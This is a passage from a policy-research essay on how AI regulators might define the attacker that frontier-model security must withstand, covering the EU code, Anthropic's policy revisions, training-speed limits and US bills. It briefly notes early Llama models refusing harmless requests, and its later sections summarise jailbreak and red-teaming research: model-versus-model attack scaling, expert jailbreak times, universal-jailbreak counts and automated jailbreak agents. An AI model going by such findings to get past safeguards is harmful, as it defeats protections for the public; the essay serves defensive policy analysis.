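The first row uses AISI's tests and the second uses Epoch's index. The third assumes that the lag stays at about six months.

In July, the attacker has a model that got stuck after about 11 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. By October, the attacker has a model that can build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic considers its Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the first model able to do this at a sophisticated level, and Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. A developer that passed the test in July might therefore fail it in October. If the regulator had written GLM-5.2 into the rule and revised the rule once a year, the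 July result would have stood until the following summer.

With a six-month margin, the attacker would have a model that scores about 171 on Epoch's index by October 2026 instead of April 2027.

### The security goal in the EU code

The EU code combines parts of several of these designs. Developers must each set a security goal that names the attackers their protections should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers they expect. When setting this goal, they must take into account at least "the current and expected capabilities of their models".

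The last two words refer to the developer's own models. A developer must therefore reconsider its attackers when its own model becomes more dangerous or more tempting to steal, but not explicitly when a competitor's model makes attackers stronger. The two cases overlap once the developer's model is on sale and attackers can use it, but a strong open-weight release from another company can leave the security goal unchanged.

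The code also sets a fixed strength for the non-state outsiders. Its definition is almost identical to RAND's definition of an OC3 syndicate, except that it uses euros instead of dollars. Neither definition mentions the attackers' AI models.

Developers describe their security goal in a report to the European AI Office, which oversees the rules. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The AI Office could use these updates to ask which AI models a developer assumes its attackers have. It might not have to wait for a formal revision to do this, because the experts who led the drafting wanted the office to keep giving guidance on compliance as the technology develops.

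The code exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The code does not explain how to compare models that are better at different things. Open-weight models lag by about three months overall but six to seven in cybersecurity, so a developer might use a general score to justify dropping the protection of a model that is still ahead in hacking.

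### The objection that developers would face a moving target

A developer could meet the standard in August and fail it in September without changing anything. It might also have to rebuild expensive defences before they had justified their cost. Secure data centres take years to plan, while the attacker in the example above changed within three months.

The change is predictable, which partly answers this objection. The best closed models show roughly what attackers will be able to do with open-weight models some months later. AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. A few months are enough to fix software flaws, tighten access and repeat tests. For buildings and hardware, the regulator can define a strong reference attacker well in advance and keep that definition fixed, much as cryptographic standards set dates years ahead for retiring old algorithms. The EU code similarly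 lets developers add security measures in stages as their models become more capable.

This reply depends on open-weight models lagging behind closed ones. If they caught up, developers would lose their advance warning and would need a forecast to keep a margin of even a few months. A fixed definition would not solve that problem, since attackers would be just as strong whether or not the definition covered them.

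### The objection that accepted risk would creep upward

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, raises a different problem in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer can measure a new model's risk against a fixed date, such as 2023, or against what people can already do with existing models. The second method allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models can each add a small risk that seems acceptable while the total keeps growing.

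Suppose a rule allows any model that adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Ten models in a row could each add 0.09 points and pass, although together they would add 0.9 points. A single irresponsible release could also raise the baseline, so every later model would seem to add less.

In June 2025 the Forum found that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with what was already available. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before safeguards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reserved the option to reconsider their safeguards if others did not adopt similar ones. OpenAI would do so only if it confirmed that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and kept stronger safeguards than its competitor.

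The objection is strong against measuring how much risk a developer's model adds, but it applies less to updating the reference adversary. When someone releases a powerful open-weight model, an updated reference adversary becomes stronger and the developer has to do more. If the regulator measures added risk instead, the same release lets the developer do less. A regulator can update the adversary and keep the acceptable risk fixed, for instance by requiring that the updated adversary have no more than a 1% chance of stealing the weights.

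Risk could still rise if no developer can meet that limit, because the regulator would then have to refuse licences or weaken the standard. If it required developers to withstand only the attacks they can reasonably be expected to, as the NRC does for nuclear plants, it would accept more risk whenever attackers improved faster than defenders. It could at least make that added risk visible by publishing descriptions of both the strongest attacker it considers realistic and the one developers must withstand.

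Meta has since moved to a fixed baseline for deciding which harms its framework covers. In 2025, according to the Forum, Meta asked whether a model let people do something they could not do with existing tools, including other frontier models. The second version of its framework compares a model with tools other than general-purpose AI. A harm that people can cause only with AI therefore stays covered, no matter how many other models could already help them. The Forum worries that fixed baselines may cause careful developers to fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to these baselines without industry-wide standards.

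## The case for not resting a licence on any definition of the attacker

A reference adversary is useful only if somebody can build safeguards that stop it. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet protect its weights against the top-priority operations of the strongest states. If a regulator makes those states the reference adversary, it has to refuse every licence. If it chooses a weaker attacker, a developer can pass while remaining exposed to the attackers who could do the most with a stolen model. Updating the definition doesn't solve this, because a more accurate description of an attacker doesn't make it easier to stop.

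Nuclear regulators leave defence against enemy states to the military. That makes some sense for a reactor, which stays in one place where soldiers can defend it. But a foreign agency might copy model weights over a network without anyone noticing, and no army can get the copy back. AI may also increase the number of attackers nobody can stop.

On the third view, a licence should therefore depend on something other than whether the developer can stop a particular attacker. The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from each success. With 50 attempts a year and a 2% chance each, one attempt a year succeeds on average. A test against a reference adversary measures only the chance of success. If AI doubles that chance to 4%, halving either the number of attempts or the harm from each success would keep the expected harm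 the same.

A regulator could address those other factors by restricting who gets the model, limiting how fast capability grows, or requiring plans for when safeguards fail. It could also make developers publish regular assessments of the total risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy relied on a named list of attackers, but the company adopted much of this approach in 2026.

### From fixed levels to risk assessments

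Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer lists controls for future models, because Anthropic had found such lists too rigid. It calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and leaves open how a developer achieves this. Anthropic still uses the label ASL-3 for its existing protections, and promises to maintain or improve them.

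When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also described problems with the thresholds themselves. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

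The main replacement is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for better safeguards. Anthropic grades its own progress towards them but does not treat them as binding.

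Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, is the fourth revision in less than five months. Two of the four revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Version 3.4, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A regulator that defines dangerous capabilities instead of attackers may therefore have to revise its definitions just as much.

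### What one company cannot do alone

Anthropic found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost. It doubts that this will hold for higher levels, where one company would find some tasks, such as protecting against misuse by states, difficult or impossible. It also cites RAND's conclusion that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

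Competition is the other obstacle. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the world may become less safe. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

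Anthropic makes some promises that depend on competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their level of safety, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but a binding rule would matter most in that kind of race.

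### What the change gave up

The list of attackers in version 2.2 gave outsiders something to hold Anthropic to. Because the company's promise about corporate espionage teams was in writing, Oliver Habryka could argue that the company was breaking it. Version 3.4 omits the list, so a critic must now show that Anthropic's argument about risk is weak. That is harder than showing that a named group could get in, especially when parts of the argument are secret.

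A strong argument is also easier to produce than a good score on a fixed measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make this point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, where they compare a numerical limit on AI training with a promise to write a viable safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They consider the numerical limit harder to game because it is concrete. Anthropic partly agrees, since it expects developers to differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

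For now, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve a report if the decision rests heavily on the claim that competitors' models make the added risk small. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Trust can also request a review at any time. A yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

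One of the reports shows how much depends on judgement. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A fixed policy might never have made Anthropic admit this publicly. But if a licence depended on the report, the regulator would have to decide whether "low" was low enough, with less evidence than it had for the previous model.

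### The attackers in Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic did not actually stop defining attackers. It writes that it prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should make "and what sorts of actors it should address". Its recommendations to the industry in version 3.4 name them:

| What the AI can do | Whom the argument must cover | Protection that Anthropic expects |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and relatively small teams | Safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably; precautions against opportunistic theft |
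| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types of such weapons | Well-funded and well-staffed groups | Stronger safeguards; security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Commit sabotage, because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access | The AI systems themselves | Monitoring, restricted access and tests of the models' abilities and tendencies |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Any group of users, including those backed by leading states; insiders up to the chief executive; the AI systems themselves | Security roughly at SL4; strict internal controls; high standards of evidence |

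The definitions have become more detailed since February. Version 3.0 gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of who might develop new weapons with AI. Version 3.4 describes a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The question is whether AI would let such a programme do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. Anthropic has therefore kept a fixed baseline here.

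The last row also leaves a gap, because it covers groups backed by the leading states but expects only SL4, which RAND did not design to stop those states' top-priority operations. Anthropic would set the exact requirement by the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, whose members would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. That attacker would then depend on who had joined the regime, and could become weaker as soon as a powerful state joined.

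### Restricting who gets the model

A developer can release a powerful model to selected users and give everyone else a more limited version. Anthropic did this on November 9, 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

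Giving only trusted users the less restricted version reduces the number of attempted attacks, because most attackers never reach it. It also lets defenders use abilities that the developer blocks for the public. Anthropic's policy had allowed such exceptions since 2024. A system open to everyone had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, while for trusted users Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring.

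Governments can restrict access too. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6's release at the US government's request, as Lawfare reported in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The White House's review framework is officially voluntary, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

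Somebody still has to decide whom to trust, and that requires an idea of the attacker. Checking company registrations will stop an amateur who invents a laboratory, but it may not stop a state agency that runs a real one. An attacker can also break into an approved organisation's account or recruit one of its employees, and unauthorised users did get access to the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The chance that an approved organisation lets an attacker in depends on who the attacker is. If a developer approves 100 organisations and each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 63%.

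The same problem remains when a company keeps a model internal. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a model called Model 2 in its risk report, but used it heavily for programming and other internal work. Ordinary customers could not misuse Model 2, but employees could, and outsiders could try to steal it.

Restrictions also become less useful as other models catch up. OpenAI expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. It refers to a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best AI can help defenders first. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the window may be about that long. OpenAI has also argued for spreading access widely, because it thinks the future will be safer if more people can help build resilience. If only a few hundred organisations can use the best model, a small hospital has to wait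 for a wider release, which its attackers can use too.

### Limiting how fast capability grows

Slower AI development would reduce the harm from a successful theft or jailbreak, because the model would be less capable. It would also give defenders more time before attackers get equally strong models. Support for some kind of limit grew inside AI companies during 2026. In July, Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta wanted Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

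In November Pachocki proposed a way to measure such a limit. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower figure means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to pass a stated milestone.

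Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and passing each one would require evidence of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

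Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but thought pretraining scores alone were a poor basis for a limit. These scores don't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, or loss, but scored 127 and 149 on overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but an ability score of only 137, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

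Kaplan also thought developers could worsen the score at almost no cost without making the model weaker, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

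The measure can be partly repaired. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to the limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could test all developers on a shared dataset and that auditors would catch the crudest attempts to game the measure. They favour the proposal despite its gaps, partly because companies could add further limits once they had accepted one.

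How long a limit would delay progress is uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares the progress of open-weight reasoning models at a constant perplexity with that of the best open-weight models overall. The constant-perplexity group improved about half as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, six months of normal progress would take at most about 11 or 12 months under a limit, or between 8 and 17 months across that interval. The extra time would help defenders who need to replace hardware. But a company under a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training, so the delay could be shorter.

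A limit also gives thieves a new target. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies could not fully use, and Larsen and colleagues warn that others could steal these methods. A spy who took them to a developer outside the agreement could help it overtake everyone who had kept to the limit. The regulator would then have to ask how well each company protects its research, and against which attackers.

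### Planning for safeguards to fail

A licence for an AI model could follow the NRC's approach to aircraft crashes and focus on limiting the damage. The developer would have to show how it would detect a failure, stop the misuse and help others contain the harm.

One way to avoid resting a licence on a definition of the attacker is to use several layers of protection, so that a single failure is not enough for an attack to succeed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this defence in depth. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past each of four layers, its chance of getting past all four is 1 in 10,000, but if the same skill defeats every layer, the chance is still 10%. AI could make such shared failures more common by giving attackers a broad range of skills at once, so a regulator can't judge the layers without some idea of what the attacker can do.

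After a jailbreak, a developer can close accounts, fix the flaw and withdraw the model if necessary. None of this works if the weights are stolen, so any remaining protection has to come from outside the company. For AI that could help develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. These preparations would help whether the attacker used a stolen model, an open-weight model or no AI at all, so they come closest to not needing a reference adversary. But a developer cannot build a country's public health system, and a licence can hardly depend on whether the government has done so.

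### Three bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by December 4, 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would require:

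- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. It relies mainly on evaluation and the power to block a model.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Developers would also be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

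A regulator could use any of these powers without a written reference adversary. Liability comes closest to avoiding the question of who the attacker might be, because a court can look at what happened instead of predicting it. But liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes, since the damage could far exceed what a company can pay.

Approval requires the regulator to decide in advance. Suppose a developer applies to release a model that can write exploits, with safeguards that stop amateurs but not a well-funded criminal group. An evaluator who worries mainly about amateurs will approve it, while one who worries about criminal groups will refuse. If the law doesn't say which attacker counts, the evaluator's own assumption becomes the standard, and the developer may not learn what it is until the decision. By contrast, nuclear plant operators with clearance can read even the secret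 parts of the NRC's definition of the attacker.

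## Do stronger AI models get past safeguards more often?

The case for updating the reference adversary depends on attackers getting stronger as their AI models improve. They may not get better at jailbreaking, because developers keep improving their safeguards too. If safeguards improve fast enough, attackers with better models will succeed no more often than before, and a regulator will have less reason to revise the definition.

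When researchers set AI models to attack each other, the more capable attackers succeed more often. But professional testers have needed much longer to break some newer systems than older ones.

### Models attacking other models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used 22 models as attackers and 29 as targets, for a total of more than 600 pairs. Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The attackers were open-weight models, and the researchers first removed their safeguards so they would not refuse to take part. The targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

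Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using automated methods that imitate human testers. A pair's success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, under whichever method did best.

The researchers measured general ability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They converted each score p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The capability gap is the difference between the two logits:

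gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is zero if the models score equally, positive if the attacker is ahead and negative if the target is ahead.

The researchers then fitted a separate straight line for each target:

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

Here k is how quickly attacks become more successful as the attacker's ability increases relative to the target's, and b is how vulnerable the target is to an attacker of equal ability. Each target needs its own line because developers put very different amounts of work into safety training. For the typical target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages.

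An attacker's average success across all targets rose almost in proportion to its exam score. But success against a particular target dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose an attacker and a target both answer 50% of the exam questions correctly. The typical line predicts these success rates as the models improve:

| What changes | Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
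|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 31% |
| Both models improve equally | 75% | 75% | 0 | 31% |
| Only the attacker improves | 75% | 50% | 1.10 | 75% |
| Only the target improves | 50% | 75% | −1.10 | 6% |

Two improvements count as equal if they change the logit by the same amount. Going from 50% to 75% accuracy triples the odds of a correct answer, from 1:1 to 3:1. Going from 75% to 90% triples them again, so it counts as an equal improvement even though it adds fewer percentage points.

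Attackers keep improving after a model goes on sale. In the example, the model's safeguards go from stopping about two thirds of requests to stopping a quarter, unless the developer strengthens them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

A newly released model is usually more capable than its predecessor. If attackers' models improve at the same rate, the capability gap between them and the models they attack stays the same, and so does the predicted success rate. The study therefore doesn't imply that each generation of models will be easier to jailbreak than the last, unless attackers' models are catching up or developers put less work into safeguards.

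### Where the capability gap can mislead

A model's exam score is a rough measure of how well it resists attacks. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Some were so cautious that they also refused harmless requests. Later Llama models, like the other models, resisted attacks about as well as their scores predicted. A developer can make a model much harder to jailbreak than its general ability suggests, but can lose that advantage in the next version.

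The score is also a rough measure of attacking ability. Success in attacking other models correlated more closely with scores on the exam's social science sections, such as psychology, than with scores on its science and engineering sections. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters, but a correlation cannot show this.

They also warned that a model trained specifically for jailbreaking could be far more dangerous than its exam score implied. In 2025 such models often did poorly against targets they had not trained on. In July 2026, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reported that an attack model trained at OpenAI found more successful attacks than human testers, mainly in getting models to obey instructions planted in material they read, and that it also worked against unfamiliar models. OpenAI used it to strengthen GPT-5.6. An attacker with enough money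 could presumably train a similar model, and its MMLU-Pro score would not reveal its skill at jailbreaking.

The study provides less evidence about the best-protected systems. Every closed model in it outscored every attacker, so it includes no attacker stronger than a leading commercial model. Most of the targets were open-weight models, whereas developers now protect the strongest closed models with filters and monitoring. Those filters are separate from the model, so they don't improve just because the model scores higher on an exam.

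The exam is also becoming too easy to separate the best models. Raising a score from 98% to 99% increases its logit by 0.70, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%. A few badly written questions could therefore greatly change the measured gap between two leading models. A regulator using this method today would need a harder test.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast how well people would do, treating a human tester as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%. On the typical line, this tester would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable model, but on less than 1% against a model that scored 99%. The forecast assumes that people attack roughly as the automated methods do, with a few dozen attempts at each request, but professional testers can spend days on one system and reuse what they learn.

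### The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak times

Professional testers could still get past AI models' safeguards in late 2025. AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers they got with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

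Breaking the safeguards took more work on the newer system, however. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours of expert time, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

This comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it is little guide to the average model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. However, AISI's testers were improving their methods over the same period, so the later system may have been more than 40 times as hard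 to break for a tester whose methods had not improved.

AISI attributes most of the progress to the work companies put into safeguards. To test whether smarter models resist attacks better, it used data from a public competition in which people attacked AI systems, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies noted that the trend was positive but small compared with the fortyfold change.

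Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer link, with the target's exam score accounting for 83% of the variation in vulnerability after they excluded the four early Llama models. Their targets ranged from a model with about a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and capability is likely to matter more over such a wide range. Among leading models with similar abilities, the developer's effort can easily matter more than a small difference in exam scores. The two studies also used different attackers, with people in the competition and AI models in Panfilov's study.

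The two results conflict less than they seem to. AISI's R² compares targets and does not measure what happens when attackers improve. It casts doubt on the idea that capability alone makes a model harder to attack, but not on the finding that more capable attackers succeed more often. If both results are right, the second row of the example above is too optimistic, because equal improvements in attacker and target would help the attacker more. The developer would need better filters, training and testing to make up the difference.

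### Results for the models of 2026

The models in AISI's 2025 report are now several generations old. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, put four newer ones through the same set of tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 candidate jailbreaks that a program assembled at random and 500 that experts helped design. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, including biological weapons and cyber attacks.

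| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

All four were flagship models on the market in the same month, yet their costs differed more than a hundredfold. The most likely explanation is how much effort each developer made. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, and notes that the methods are public and already in use. Attackers can switch to the least protected model that is capable enough for the job, so progress by the best developers only partly protects the public.

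Newer versions did not always resist attacks better. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in every other area they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. The previous Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had already withstood every attack in the test.

Withstanding this test is a limited achievement because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's answers and still tend to work. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack and nearly 8,000 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attempts, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes.

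Human experts have also got further than FAR.AI's test. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. SC Media reported that they also took a few hours to jailbreak the launch version of Claude Fable 5 for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days they could get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but they never got it to finish a long attack.

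OpenAI reported a large improvement that September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by almost four fifths. The system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, reports that Astra is also more robust over longer tasks, which OpenAI confirmed in further rounds of automated attacks.

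GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% in OpenAI's test looks poor for a model that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. This may be because OpenAI measured how often the model itself refuses, while FAR.AI attacked the model together with its filters. The tests also used different jailbreaks. A success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacks and the active safeguards.

Astra is much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that may not be why it is safer. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the protections, and credits new training techniques for the higher refusal rate. Scores from the security company F5 suggest that capability alone has little effect on security. In August 2026, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 a security score of 97.4 and Claude Opus 5 a score of 94.7, although Haiku's average performance was less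 than half as good. The Anthropic models near the top of the table were all within four points of each other.

### Why expert hours are becoming a poor unit

AISI's jailbreak times were informative because people did most of the searching for jailbreaks. Few people had the skill, so most attackers could not have found a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours. Davies already called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and wanted a better one.

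AI can now do much of this work. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) found that four AI models jailbroke nine widely used models with an overall success rate of 97.14%, working without supervision after receiving their instructions. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

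Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to jailbreak a system by hand. A year later, another expert spends one hour setting up an AI model, which finds a jailbreak over the weekend. Measured in expert hours, the safeguards have become 40 times weaker, although the developer has not changed them. If the developer then improves the safeguards so that the search takes ten weekends instead of one, the expert still spends only an hour, and the measure shows no improvement.

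Expert hours also no longer indicate how many people could mount the attack. The supply of skilled testers grows slowly, but anyone with enough money can run 100 copies of a model at once. SC Media quotes AISI as saying that the time and effort it spent on Claude Fable 5 were not a measure of the safeguards' relative robustness, because the testing period was short and the testers had to adapt their methods.

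Newer measures still include human effort. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks rates how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for ease of discovery. If AI reduces those months to days, the same jailbreak should get a higher score.

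The first point can instead lower the score. Anthropic judges new ability against the tools available at the time. Its example is a jailbroken model that can find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before then but would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a regulator could not use the scale to tell whether safeguards had improved since last year.

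Counting the attacker's computing is a more stable option. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the "work factor" from computer security, which is the computing effort needed to break a system. The paper adds up the arithmetic operations used in an attack by the model that writes the attempts, the target model and the model that judges the answers. It then reports the average effort at which attacks succeed on half of the requests. If attacks broke one model on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both would have a success rate of 100% after ten attempts, but their work factors would differ.

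Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this on ten small open-weight models. The effort needed to attack a single model varied up to about fivefold depending on the type of harm. Further training did not always make attacks harder. In one family, the attack requiring the least computation took 52 trillion operations at an early stage of safety and instruction training, but 26 trillion on the final version.

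The amount of computing an attack takes is an imperfect measure of how well a model resists it. For one type of attack, breaking a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 times as much computing as breaking one with half a billion. But the larger model needs about 14 times as much computing to produce each word, so most of the difference may come from running the target rather than from its resistance. When an attacker uses a commercial model over the internet, the provider does that computing. Outsiders also can't calculate the measure for closed models whose size is secret.

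FAR.AI's cost estimates are useful because money is easier to compare. They cover searching with its toolkit, but not building the toolkit or hiring someone who knows how to use it. Skill still made a big difference. For Grok 4.5, 6% of random candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. Prices also fall as computing gets cheaper, so testers should record the attacking model, the amount of computing and the hours of human help along with the price.

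### A measurement that would settle the dispute

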